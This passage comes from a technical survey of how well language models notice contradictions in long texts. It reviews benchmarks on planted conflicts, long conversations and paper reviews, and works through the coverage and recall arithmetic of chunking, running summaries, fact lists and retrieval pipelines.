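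More recent results suggest that better models still make both kinds of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on a mix of *CONTRADOC* documents and step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems. The average of the share of contradictory items it flagged and the share of consistent items it cleared was 77%. By the same measure, GPT-4o's answers on *CONTRADOC* alone come to 68%. GPT-6 Sol was asked for a verdict without an explanation, so it may do better when it has to quote evidence.

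A model may also fail to report a conflict because it is working on another task. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, added contradictory statements to short descriptions of US tax cases. In one case, a couple filed their taxes both jointly and separately. The models had to calculate the tax, or return no answer if the facts didn't determine one. Four models that were accurate on the original cases withheld an answer in at most 15% of the contradictory cases. In 63% to 76% of the contradictory cases, they returned the amount that had been correct before the change.

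When Sadowski and Chudziak instead asked the same four models whether the facts were complete and consistent, the models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. They could therefore find and compare the statements in most cases. But a model calculating a tax bill may use one filing status without ever comparing it with the other, so a model that doesn't mention the conflict may not have noticed it.

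## Do models mention a contradiction when they were not asked to look for one?

Most people who give a model a long document ask it a question about the document or want a summary or review, and don't ask it to look for contradictions. A buyer might ask how long the machine's warranty lasts, and a model that finds the 24-month clause can answer without reaching the 12-month one. To warn the buyer, it has to do more than the question requires and point out that the contract gives two answers.

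Unlike an open search, this task gives the model no sign that contradictions matter, but the question names a subject, which narrows the search almost as much as a targeted check does. A model that doesn't mention the conflict may have missed one or both clauses, failed to compare them, or detected the conflict without reporting it. It may also have treated one clause as overriding the other.

### Three answers to one question

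Kurfalı and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, planted three incompatible answers to the same question in Wikipedia articles cut to 5,000 words, or about 7,000 tokens. One question was "What is the capital of Xaltruvia?", and the planted answers were Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. All four names are invented, so training data can't supply the answer. Since no planted answer is more correct than the others, the only sound response is to mention the conflict.

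The researchers varied how often each statement appeared (once, twice or five times), the order of the three statements, and whether the article was on the same topic as the question. They also used seven layouts. In six of them, the statements were either one after another or about 350 tokens apart, at the beginning, middle or end of the text. In the seventh, they were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. This produced about 1,760 texts. The prompt contained only the text, the question and the word "Answer:".

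| Model | One name | Several names | No answer, or doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Average of 10 models | 82.6% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

On average, at most 17% of the answers mentioned a conflict. The true share may be lower, because a model can list two names without saying that they conflict, and the last column includes answers claiming that the text didn't contain the information.

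By contrast, two larger models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, consistently detected the conflict in a trial with the first 50 texts and typically refused to settle on one name. Kurfalı and Östling didn't test them further, partly because of the cost.

This explains why descriptions of the study disagree. Kurfalı and Östling conclude in their abstract that models almost always fail to signal uncertainty, while Lovering and colleagues cite the study as showing frequent detection. The abstract roughly fits the ten models in the full experiment, though "almost always" is too strong for Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Lovering and colleagues' description fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were tested on a small sample that may not have covered every layout.

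The prompt was apparently the same for all of them, so the difference probably lies in the models. Size doesn't fully explain it, because Llama 3.2 3B gave a single name about as often as the 70B model. Training may also matter, since the three Qwen models appear to be base versions, which continue a text and haven't been trained to follow instructions. A single name is a natural continuation after "Answer:".

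The researchers give these rates for each model but not for each layout, so we can't tell whether models mentioned the conflict less often when the statements were farther apart. But models certainly ignored conflicts between neighbouring sentences. The three statements were adjacent in three of the seven layouts. Even if the few responses in which Gemma 2 9B didn't give a single name all came from those layouts, it still gave a single name for about 96% of the texts in them.

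### How models choose between conflicting statements

When a model gives only one answer, the buyer needs to know which clause it is likely to pick. Kurfalı and Östling measured this mainly by comparing the probabilities that eight open models gave the three names.

Repetition had the most consistent effect. The researchers express it as an odds ratio, which shows how much a model's preference for a name grows, relative to another name, when the text repeats it. If the three names are otherwise equally attractive and one has an odds ratio of r, the model picks that name with probability

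r / (r + 2).

With no repetition, r is 1 and the probability is one third. When a name appeared five times, r was 2.3 for Llama 3.3 70B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 63 for Llama 3.1 8B, giving probabilities of 54%, 74% and 97%. These figures are for statements grouped at the start of an article on an unrelated topic. Repetition usually mattered less when the article was on the question's topic. For example, Gemma 2 9B's odds ratio fell from 26 to about 8.

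Choosing the statement that a text repeats most often is sometimes reasonable, but it can hide an important exception. If a contract mentions a 24-month warranty five times and limits it to 12 months once, in the annex, a model that does this will probably answer "24 months" and not mention the annex.

The effect of position was less consistent. Some models usually picked the last statement when it came at the end of the text, just before the question. With the three statements spaced about 350 tokens apart near the end, Gemma 2 27B picked the last one 96% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B did so 80% of the time. But when the statements were grouped at the beginning, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were about eight times as likely to pick the first as the third. The abstract describes a consistent bias towards recent statements, but in their discussion the researchers find no general effect of this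 kind.

Position effects also depended on the measurement method. Qwen 2.5 32B gave the second statement a higher probability than the first, but chose it less often in its written answers. Across the eight open models, the most probable name matched the written answer in only 68% of cases. Repeating a name increased its chances by both measures, and did so again in tests with other invented names and with real countries.

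### Conversations of up to 10 million tokens

Users can also contradict themselves over months of conversation with an assistant. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built the BEAM benchmark from 100 generated conversations of about 100,000 to 10 million tokens each. Each conversation comes with 20 questions that test ten abilities. Two of the questions concern a contradiction between things the user said in different parts of the conversation.

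In one example, the user says they have never attended a property webinar or investor meetup, but also mentions attending a webinar about rental housing in Turkey. The question is "Have I ever attended any real estate webinars or investor meetups?" A model wrote these questions under instructions to make them sound like ordinary requests for information and not hint at a contradiction, and people then checked them.

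A full score requires more than noticing the conflict. The answer has to meet four criteria:

- It points out that the information is contradictory.
- It mentions one claim.
- It mentions the other claim.
- It asks the user which claim is correct.

Another model gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is their average. An assistant that points out the conflict and describes both sides, but doesn't ask which is right, gets 0.75. One that only answers that the user attended a webinar on Turkey gets at most 0.25.

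Some of the questions may also have a defensible answer that the criteria don't reward. If a user wrote "I have never attended a webinar" in March and attended one in May, the right answer in June to whether they have attended one is yes. Timing can't explain other contradictions, such as one in which a man has never been to a jazz festival, yet the user met him at one in 2015. BEAM also has questions about updated information, for which the correct response is to give only the latest value, so a model has to distinguish a contradiction from a change in the user's circumstances.

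### Scores too low to show an effect of distance

Tavakoli and colleagues tested four models in three ways: with as much of the conversation as fitted into the context window, with a few retrieved passages, and with a memory system the researchers built. In the main results, no combination of model and method scored above 0.053 on the contradiction questions at any length. The table shows the scores of models that received the conversation directly.

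| Model | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.025 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

The models did better on questions about a single fact than on contradiction questions, scoring between 0.27 and 0.51 in the shortest conversations. They could often find one relevant statement but almost never gave the kind of answer that the contradiction questions require.

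These scores are too low to show whether distance makes contradictions harder to notice. At the shortest length there are 40 contradiction questions, so one perfect answer adds 0.025 to the average. Gemini's score of 0.006 amounts to meeting one criterion out of 160. Even if greater distance had made every contradiction impossible to detect, Qwen's score could have fallen by only 0.031, slightly more than one perfect answer adds. Wan and Chen's test had the opposite problem of being too easy.

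Qwen's results show that the differences mean little. It scored higher on the 10-million-token conversations than on the shortest ones, although its context window held little more than 1% of each long conversation, so in most cases it can't have received both contradictory statements.

Changing the setup didn't help much. Retrieving 15 passages instead of five raised one score from 0.017 to 0.071, the highest in the paper. The score of 0.43 in one table must be a misprint for 0.043, because the column's stated average is only possible with the lower figure.

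Tavakoli and colleagues also read wrong answers from their memory system. Often the system had supplied only one side of the contradiction, so the model had nothing to compare it with. In other cases, the model had both sides but favoured one because of its position or because it appeared more often, much as the models did with the capital of Xaltruvia. The paper doesn't report how common each failure was.

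### Later results on the same questions

Several systems scored far higher on BEAM's contradiction questions in 2026. All of them store a conversation outside the model and retrieve parts of it to answer a question.

*Eywa* (2026) describes a memory system that keeps the original messages as evidence and uses extracted facts only to index them. The system averaged 0.93 on 70 contradiction questions, with 52 perfect answers. The other 18 averaged about 0.74, roughly the score for meeting three of the four criteria.

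*MemStrata* (2026) compares a memory system with plain retrieval of similar passages, using the same model to write the answers. On 30 BEAM contradiction questions about conversations of up to a million tokens, the memory system scored 0.79 and plain retrieval scored 0.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few questions. The developers had used other BEAM questions about the same conversations in earlier experiments, so the conversations weren't entirely new to them.

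The score for plain retrieval is more surprising, because Tavakoli and colleagues scored about 0.03 with the same basic method on conversations of that length. A high score therefore doesn't require an elaborate memory system. A better model for writing the answers probably contributed to the improvement, but the amount of retrieved text and the instructions may matter too. A prompt that tells the model to mention conflicting statements would make the questions much easier, since they are hard partly because they don't hint at a conflict.

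Some of the gap may come from differences in scoring. *MemStrata* uses GPT-5.5 as the judge, while *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 mini, the default in BEAM's code. *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini with a judging setup it describes as corrected, which suggests that an earlier setup was flawed.

However, some results are still low. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), which marks each answer as either right or wrong, the memory system Mem0 solved 5 of 70 contradiction questions. The paper's own system solved 29, and a version that treated all kinds of memory alike solved 19. Mem0 did as well as the other two on questions about updated facts, solving 34 of 70. A system that replaces old facts with new ones would produce this pattern, because it would answer questions about updates correctly but discard one side of a contradiction before anyone asked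 about it.

These scores leave room for an effect of distance to appear, but they are averages over all the questions, not separate results for near and far statements. Retrieval can also reduce the distance between two statements, because the model that writes the answer receives a short selection of passages, in which statements from opposite ends of a conversation can be next to each other.

### Reviews of papers with a planted contradiction

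A reviewer of a scientific paper has more reason to mention a contradiction than an assistant answering a simple question, because a review is supposed to point out weaknesses. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether automated reviews mention contradictions. They made 1,164 altered versions of 257 papers from five AI conferences, planting one contradiction in each version.

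Gemini 2.5 Pro first broke each paper down into claims, evidence, methods and other elements, and mapped how these support one another. GPT-4.1 then rewrote a paragraph so that it contradicted one of the elements. In one paper, the claim that an image model can defend itself against attacks without outside help became a claim that it can't. A review system then received the paper with the altered paragraph in place of the original.

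The model o3 judged whether each review had caught the contradiction. A review that disputed the altered claim without noticing that the paper contradicted itself wasn't supposed to count.

| Review system | Model | All contradictions caught | Contradictions of a main claim caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR, four reviews | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| MLR, one review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 60.8% |
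| LLM-Review | Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.4% | 35.4% |
| AI Reviewer | o4-mini | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| LLM-Review | GPT-4.1 | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| AgentReview | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 14.8% |

MLR, Teo and colleagues' own system, has the model outline the paper, take detailed and critical notes, and then write the review. With four reviews, a contradiction counted as caught if any of them mentioned it. If each review had an independent 28.3% chance of catching a given contradiction, four reviews would catch 74% of them. They actually caught 41%, so the reviews must often have missed the same ones.

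The researchers attribute LLM-Review's improvement from 6.4% to 16.4% to the change of model, but they also removed a limit that had cut papers off after 6,500 tokens. The GPT-4.1 version may have missed some contradictions because they were in text it never received.

The true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. Of 50 reviews that had caught the contradiction according to a manual check, o3 classified 87% correctly. If that holds generally, MLR's four reviews caught about 47% of the contradictions. However, planted contradictions may be easier to catch than real ones, since human raters found that 34% of a sample of 50 planted contradictions didn't fit smoothly into the surrounding text.

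Teo and colleagues also report that detection falls with "node distance", the number of steps between the altered element and a main claim on their map of the paper. They use it to measure how serious an error is, not distance in the text. With four reviews, MLR caught 73% of the contradictions of a main claim but only 21% of those four steps away.

Several things other than how well the model reads could explain that drop. Papers usually repeat their main claims in the abstract, introduction and conclusion, so an altered claim contradicts several other passages, while a minor detail may appear only once. In one example, GPT-4.1 changed a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 and the number of steps in a procedure from two to five. Unless the paper gives the original values elsewhere, nothing in it contradicts the new ones.

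MLR's instructions also tell the model to pick out a few points for the review and to concentrate on major problems, so the model may have noticed some minor contradictions and left them out. The low rates for minor errors are therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't find them.

Reviews caught fewer real errors. Teo and colleagues ran the same systems on 211 papers, mostly in mathematics and physics, that their authors had withdrawn. MLR's review mentioned the exact problem stated as the reason for withdrawal in 16% of cases, and a similar problem in 26%. Many of these errors, such as flawed proofs, aren't contradictions between two statements.

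By the looser measure, MLR's success rate fell from 32% for papers of up to 10 pages to 14% for those of 21 to 30 pages. MLR normally reads no more than 10 pages of a paper's main text, so the rate may have fallen because it never received the page with the error in some longer papers, rather than because errors are harder to detect in longer texts.

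## Which contradictions are lost when a text is checked in chunks?

Checking each chunk of a text separately and merging the reports misses contradictions between statements in different chunks. A model that receives only pages 1 to 10 of the warranty contract can't report a conflict with page 180. Sante and colleagues illustrate this problem with contract clauses that fall into different chunks, although they didn't test a checker that works this way. The reason to use chunks is that models find more contradictions in short texts than in long ones, and ten pages of the contract contain far fewer clauses to search than the whole. How many contradictions are lost depends on the length of the chunks and on how far apart contradictory statements usually are.

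### How far a chunk can reach

Programs often overlap neighbouring chunks so that a cut is less likely to separate two statements that are close together. The survey *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) describes such a "sliding window" by the length of each chunk and the step between the starts of consecutive chunks. If chunks are w tokens long and one starts every s tokens, neighbouring chunks overlap by w − s tokens.

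Suppose two statements are d tokens apart, with the first at position x and the second at x + d. To contain both, a chunk has to start no later than x and end no earlier than x + d. Its start must therefore lie between x + d − w and x, a range of w − d tokens. Since a chunk starts every s tokens, the chance that the two statements share one is:

- 1 if d is at most w − s, because the range is then at least s tokens long and always includes the start of a chunk;
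- (w − d)/s if d is between w − s and w;
- 0 if d is greater than w.

With 8,000-token chunks that start every 6,000 tokens, two statements 1,000 tokens apart always share a chunk. The chance that they share one falls to (8,000 − 5,000)/6,000, or 50%, at a distance of 5,000 tokens, and is zero at 20,000. The two warranty clauses are 106,000 tokens apart, so only a chunk almost as long as the contract could contain both.

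More overlap helps only when the statements are less than one chunk length apart. The next table shows the effect of different steps on the 120,000-token contract with 8,000-token chunks. Each of the last four columns gives the chance that two statements at that column's distance share a chunk.

| Step (tokens) | Overlap (tokens) | Chunks | Tokens read | 1,000 apart | 5,000 apart | 7,000 apart | 20,000 apart |
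|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0 | 15 | 120,000 | 88% | 38% | 13% | 0% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 158,000 | 100% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 5,000 | 39 | 310,000 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 113 | 904,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Increasing the overlap from 2,000 to 7,000 tokens makes the model read almost six times as much text, yet still no chunk contains two statements that are 20,000 tokens apart. Longer chunks could contain statements that are further apart, but the model would again have difficulty searching a long text.

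Chunking can also leave out the end of a text. In the survey's example, a program cuts 1,000 tokens into six 200-token chunks that start every 150 tokens. The sixth ends at token 950, so no chunk contains the last 50 tokens. If the number of chunks were rounded down in the same way for the contract, it would get 19 chunks instead of 20, and the model would never receive its last 4,000 tokens, or almost seven pages.

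### How far apart real contradictions lie

If two contradictory clauses fell at random places in the contract, 8,000-token chunks that start every 6,000 tokens would contain both only about 8% of the time, so checking each chunk separately could find at most about 8% of such contradictions. In a 12,000-token story, the same settings produce just two chunks. They separate a pair of statements only if one is in the first 6,000 tokens and the other is in the last 4,000. This happens a third of the time, so the method could find up to two thirds of the randomly placed contradictions in the story.

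Real contradictions don't occur at random positions. In the model-written stories that Li and colleagues analysed, the average gap between conflicting passages was between 23% and 31% of the story's length for contradictions about geography, dates, quantities, characters' memories, the rules of the story's world and names. Only slips in narrative perspective had a much shorter average gap, at 4.7%.

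In a story of 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens, those six averages correspond to 2,800 to 3,700 tokens, and the average for perspective slips corresponds to about 560 tokens. An 8,000-token chunk is long enough to hold the average pair of any type, but a 2,000-token chunk is long enough only for the average pair of perspective slips.

How many contradictions are lost depends on the spread of distances as well as the average. If every pair of contradictory statements were 3,700 tokens apart, 72% of the pairs would fall within a single chunk under the 8,000-token settings. If half the pairs were 500 tokens apart and half 6,900, the average would be the same, but only 59% would fall within a single chunk.

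It is also unclear whether the gaps grow with the length of the text. If the percentages held for the 120,000-token contract, the six average gaps would be 28,000 to 37,000 tokens, and 8,000-token chunks would miss most of those contradictions. If writers instead tend to contradict something they wrote a few pages earlier, however long the text is, chunks would miss far fewer. Contracts may also differ from stories, since an annex copied from an older contract can contradict a clause anywhere in the new one.

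Two passages that contradict each other can be in different documents. Baker, Kuo and Pollas (2026), in *Policy Central*, describe a system that searches about 84 policy documents of a US police department for rules that conflict, repeat one another or otherwise belong together. They tested it on 127 related pairs of sections, and their recall figures imply that 74 of these pairs came from two different documents. Checking each chunk of each document separately would miss all 74. The share of such pairs partly reflects how they selected them, so it isn't an estimate of how often police rules conflict across documents.

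### When chunks beat the whole text

Chunking can still give better results if a model does badly enough on the whole text. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of error: connections between chunks that can't be seen in any single chunk, confusion that grows with the length of the input, and mistakes in merging the partial results. In its framework, each source leaves a fraction of the ideal score, and these fractions are multiplied together. If splitting the task preserves 90% of the score, the models' mistakes on the chunks leave 80% of that, and merging leaves 95% of what remains, the system keeps 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 68%.

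The test used six tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens. One model processed each chunk, another merged the answers, and a third wrote the instructions for both. The table shows Llama 3.1 70B's scores out of 100.

| Task | 1,000-token chunks | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 99 | 99 | 100 | 91 | 15 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | 47 | 50 | 57 | 39 | 9 |
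| Answer open questions | 44 | 55 | 63 | 41 | 56 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | 15 | 46 | 26 | 31 | 23 |
| Summarise a text | 16 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 19 |
| Identify a masked character in a script | 4 | 5 | 7 | 17 | 18 |

Reading in chunks of a suitable size beat reading the whole text on five of the six tasks. On the number task, Llama scored 57 with 16,000-token chunks, while GPT-4o scored 33 reading the whole list. The exception was the last task, in which a model had to work out who a character was from conversations throughout a script. Llama scored 18 when it read the whole script and 7 with 16,000-token chunks.

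Finding the second-smallest number in a long list is easy to split because each model can return the two smallest numbers in its chunk, and the answer must be among them. No equally short report would preserve every contradiction in a text. The model that reads page 3 doesn't see page 180, where the length of the warranty matters, so it would have to pass on every clause that might conflict with something elsewhere. In this respect, an open search for contradictions is more like identifying the character than finding the number.

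None of the six tasks involved contradictions, and the models date from 2024. Chunking helped most where models given the whole text had almost completely failed. GPT-4o looked up the right value every time even at 128,000 tokens, so chunking could not improve its accuracy there. Newer models that handle long texts better have less to gain from chunking, but they would still miss just as many contradictions between statements in different chunks.

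Xu and colleagues also tried overlapping Llama's chunks by 1,000 tokens. With 16,000-token chunks, the model's score on open questions fell from 63 to 54, and its score for identifying characters stayed at 7. The coverage formula suggests why such a small overlap doesn't help much. If two statements are 5,000 tokens apart, extending each 16,000-token chunk by 1,000 tokens raises the chance that they fall in the same chunk only from 69% to 75%.

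For contradictions, chunking beats whole-text reading if

share of contradictions within a chunk × recall within a chunk > recall on the whole text,

assuming that merging loses nothing. The FIND results give a rough idea of the threshold. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the planted inconsistencies in the long bond disclosures and 92% in the labour reports, which average only 10,000 tokens. If it also found 92% of the inconsistencies within 10,000-token chunks of a bond disclosure, chunking would win only if at least 65% of the inconsistencies fell within a single chunk. The real threshold is probably higher, because labour reports are simpler documents.

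### Open searches lose more than targeted checks

In a targeted check, the checker can send the given statement along with every chunk. If it sends the 24-month clause with each chunk of the contract, the call that includes page 180 will contain both clauses, so the distance between them in the contract no longer matters.

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022) applied chunked checking to older NLI models, which could read only short texts. The researchers split a long document into segments, compared a given sentence with the segments and combined the results. They found that this helped when the document was too long for the model. A contradiction can still be missed if it depends on two segments together. For example, if one segment says the warranty lasts as long as the service plan and another gives the plan's length, neither segment alone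 contradicts a sentence that gives a different length for the warranty.

Singhal and colleagues measured something close to this difference inside a model. They trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 22 tasks, once with ordinary attention and once with attention restricted so that each document in the context could connect only to itself. Only the question and the answer could connect to all the documents. On tasks that need one pass through the text, including the targeted check for a contradiction, the restriction made almost no difference. On the ten tasks that require comparing documents with one another, including the open search, it lowered the average score at every length:

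| Length of the text (tokens) | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the score lost | 27% | 33% | 44% | 57% | 66% |

These figures are averages over ten tasks, so they don't show the loss for contradictions alone. But in a separate comparison, models from three families also did substantially worse on the open search for contradictions under the same restriction.

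Splitting a text into separate chunks cuts more connections than this experiment did. The restricted model could still draw on every document when it wrote its answer. The experiment also left unchanged the three quarters of the model's layers that use a different mechanism from ordinary attention, and these layers can carry information from one document to the next. A model that receives one chunk at a time cannot use either route to connect statements in different chunks.

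### Checking every pair of chunks

A checker can replace an open search for contradictions with targeted checks of each statement against each chunk. For the contract, with 2,000 statements and 15 chunks, this would take 30,000 model calls. Comparing every pair of statements would take almost two million. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) points out that each call may need repeating because a model's verdicts are unreliable.

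Putting two whole chunks into each call takes less compute. A text of 100,000 tokens makes 20 chunks of 5,000 tokens, which form 190 pairs. Each call contains 10,000 tokens, so the model reads 1.9 million tokens in total, 19 times the length of the text. Smaller chunks make each call easier but increase the total. With 40 chunks of 2,500 tokens, the model reads 3.9 million tokens over 780 calls.

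This method brings every pair of statements together at least once, but it checks nearby pairs more often. Two statements in the same chunk appear together in 19 calls, one for each of the other chunks, while two statements in different chunks appear together in only one. If a model has an 80% chance of detecting a contradiction in any one call, it will detect 80% of the contradictions between chunks. It will detect more of those within a chunk, but perhaps not nearly all of them, because a model often repeats the same mistake. Recall would then be higher for nearby contradictions even if distance had no effect on the model itself.

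Checking every pair of chunks can still miss contradictions that need three statements. If the three statements fall at random among 20 chunks, there is about an 86% chance (19/20 × 18/20) that they are in three different chunks, in which case no pair contains them all. Checking every group of three chunks would cover these contradictions but would take 1,140 calls and 17.1 million input tokens.

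More calls also produce more false alarms. If one call in ten produces a false report, 190 calls produce 19. When Baker and colleagues' system judged pairs of police rules, it flagged 57 as conflicts, of which 23 were real, for a precision of 40%. If real conflicts were ten times rarer, as they might be in an actual library of rules, precision would fall to about 6%.

### Passing summaries forward

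Another fix is to have the model keep a running summary. It summarizes the first chunk, reads the second chunk together with that summary, updates the summary and continues to the end. Chain of Agents, a system from 2024, passes information between chunks in this way. The model reads the text only once, plus the summaries, and a clause from page 3 can in principle still be in the summary when the model reads page 180.

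An early statement reaches a later chunk only if every summary in between keeps it. With 8,000-token chunks, the 24-month clause is in the first chunk and the 12-month clause that contradicts it is in the fourteenth, so the first clause has to survive 13 summaries. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance that it survives all 13 is 0.95 to the power of 13, or 51%. A clause in the thirteenth chunk would have to survive only one summary. Here distance does make contradictions harder to find, because each additional chunk between the two statements adds a summary that might omit the first.

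Merging the chunks in a tree reduces the number of summaries a clause passes through. *ToM* (2025), which warns that processing chunks independently may break long-range connections, combines information from the bottom of such a tree upwards. If a model summarises each of the contract's 15 chunks and then repeatedly merges neighbouring summaries in pairs, each warranty clause goes through four summaries before the two meet at the top. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a clause, the chance that both are kept is 66%. This is higher than the chain's 51%, but both clauses now have to be kept, whereas in the chain the model reads the second one in its original wording.

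Whether a summary preserves a contradiction also depends on its purpose. *LLM×MapReduce* (2024) distinguishes two problems caused by chunking. Evidence in one chunk may depend on evidence in another, and evidence in different chunks may conflict. It reports that Chain of Agents doesn't explicitly handle the second problem and did worse than LongAgent, another chunking system. But *LLM×MapReduce* handles conflicts to produce a single answer, while a contradiction checker needs to keep both sides. Replacing "24-month warranty" with "12-month warranty" in the summary at page 180 may be sensible for someone who wants one answer, but it erases the contradiction.

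### What fact lists leave out

A list of facts can preserve more detail than a summary. A model extracts the facts from each chunk, and the checker compares them with one another or with the original text. The checker cannot compare facts that the model fails to extract.

*Time as Structure* (2026), a paper on legal documents, reports a small test of this approach. Its detector found all five planted conflicts in the documents used to develop it, with no false alarms. The paper traces every miss in its tests to the extraction step. In one case the model never extracted an event, and in another it named an event in Dutch in one run and in English in the next. Inconsistent names are a particular problem for fact lists, because the program can't detect a conflict between two facts if it doesn't recognise that they concern the same event.

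Li and colleagues' checker works in a similar way, although it reads each story whole. It first extracts passages that seem likely to contradict another, then compares them in pairs. It found 60% or more of the planted errors about characters, facts and timing, but only 35% of those in narrative style. The researchers don't report how many of the missed errors involved passages the checker never extracted, so the comparison step may have caused some of the misses.

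*Policy Central* has the most detailed figures on where such a system loses contradictions. In its system, Claude Haiku first rewrites every requirement in each policy document as a single sentence. To compare two documents, Haiku checks each section of one against the full list of requirements from the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, then re-examines every match.

| What happened to the pair | Conflicts | All related pairs |
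|---|---|---|
| The text was missing from the system's index | 0 | 4 |
| The requirement was missing from the list | 0 | 3 |
| Haiku didn't flag the pair | 6 | 31 |
| Sonnet gave it the wrong label | 4 | 29 |
| The system found it | 16 | 60 |
| Total | 26 | 127 |

The system found 16 of the 26 conflicts (62%). It found 23 (88%) when Haiku checked the right section against only 16 requirements, including the right one. Most of the losses came from the two checks. Only three of the 67 pairs the system missed were lost because a requirement wasn't on the list. One such requirement was "Sworn personnel work ten hours a day, four days a week", which describes a schedule and doesn't read like a rule.

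The list may have caused more errors than those three. Sonnet was given only the rewritten requirement, not the original passage, so some of its wrong labels may come from details lost in the rewriting. Baker and colleagues also used Haiku to find candidate pairs for their benchmark. If Haiku tends to overlook a certain kind of requirement, such as those in tables, these requirements will be missing from both the list and the benchmark, and the test can't count them as missed.

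When the researchers cut the list Haiku received in each call from about 6,000 requirements to about 1,500, it found 17 conflicts instead of 12 and 57 related pairs instead of 45, at about 2.3 times the cost. Unlike the tasks that Xu and colleagues used, this one involves real contradictions, and the results show that chunking can help when the method still compares every requirement with every other. A later change improved the detection of repeated rules but lost one of the 17 conflicts. The researchers made all these changes using the same 302 pairs they used to report the results, so the final recall is probably somewhat optimistic.

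Distance has no direct role in this system, because the system compares a requirement from the first page of one document with every section of the other in the same way. It found 40 of the 74 related pairs that came from different documents (54%) and 20 of the 53 from the same document (38%). The difference could be due to chance or to the different instructions the system uses for pairs within one document, but there is no sign that more widely separated rules were harder to find.

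In the first run, software faults caused more losses than either model, removing 67 of the 127 pairs before any model compared them. Parts of split PDF files overwrote one another, and the program discarded short chunks and cut off some of the text meant for the list. The output showed no sign of these gaps, and the researchers found them only by tracing each missed pair back through the system.

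## Can retrieval bring the clashing passages together, and which does it miss?

Retrieval pairs statements by similarity, so the distance between them in the text no longer matters. If a clause on page 3 gives a machine a 24-month warranty and a clause on page 180 gives it a 12-month one, a program that groups clauses by subject will put the two together. Retrieval can miss contradictions between statements that don't look alike.

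A typical system works in four steps:

1. A model extracts the statements from the text, usually one sentence or one fact at a time.
2. An embedding model turns each statement into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. For each statement, a program finds the k statements with the most similar vectors, and each of these forms a candidate pair with it.
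4. An NLI model or a language model judges whether each candidate pair is a contradiction.

Most systems measure the similarity of two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

With k = 10, the contract's 2,000 statements produce at most 20,000 pairs for the judge, or 1% of the 1,999,000 possible ones. If all the nearest-neighbour relationships are mutual, the number falls to 10,000. Each call contains only two statements, so the judge doesn't have to search a long text.

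The length of the text can still matter. If a contract has eight clauses about warranties, the ten nearest neighbours of each clause can include all the others. A contract ten times as long might have 80 such clauses, and the 12-month clause could then rank below tenth. Raising k to 100 would solve this, but with 20,000 statements the judge would receive up to two million pairs.

### How losses multiply

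The recall of the whole system is the product of what each step keeps:

recall = share extracted × share retrieved × share recognised.

If extraction keeps 90% of the contradictions, retrieval brings together 80% of those, and the judge recognises 85% of the pairs it receives, the system finds 61% of the contradictions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85). A perfect judge would raise this only to 72%, because no later step can recover a pair that was never retrieved.

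In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a program stored the five most relevant sentences from a source text for each of 2,035 claims, and every model judged the claim from those same five sentences. This makes the comparison between models fair, but if the sentence that contradicts a claim ranks sixth or lower, all of the models miss it.

Extraction has to keep both sides of a contradiction. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for questions about scientific papers, reports that the tool's extraction step recovered 88% of the claims in a dataset annotated by people. It recovered 62% in a dataset annotated by an older language model, where annotation errors probably explain part of the shortfall. If a system keeps each statement 88% of the time, independently of the others, it keeps both sides of a contradiction only about 77% of the time.

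Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, measured what a complete pipeline misses. Their system finds figures, such as a company's net assets, that appear in several tables of a financial document, so that a simple rule can check whether they agree. The auditor's reports in their data contain 8,825 numbers on average, which form almost 39 million pairs. Both numbers refer to the same fact in about 1,130 of these pairs.

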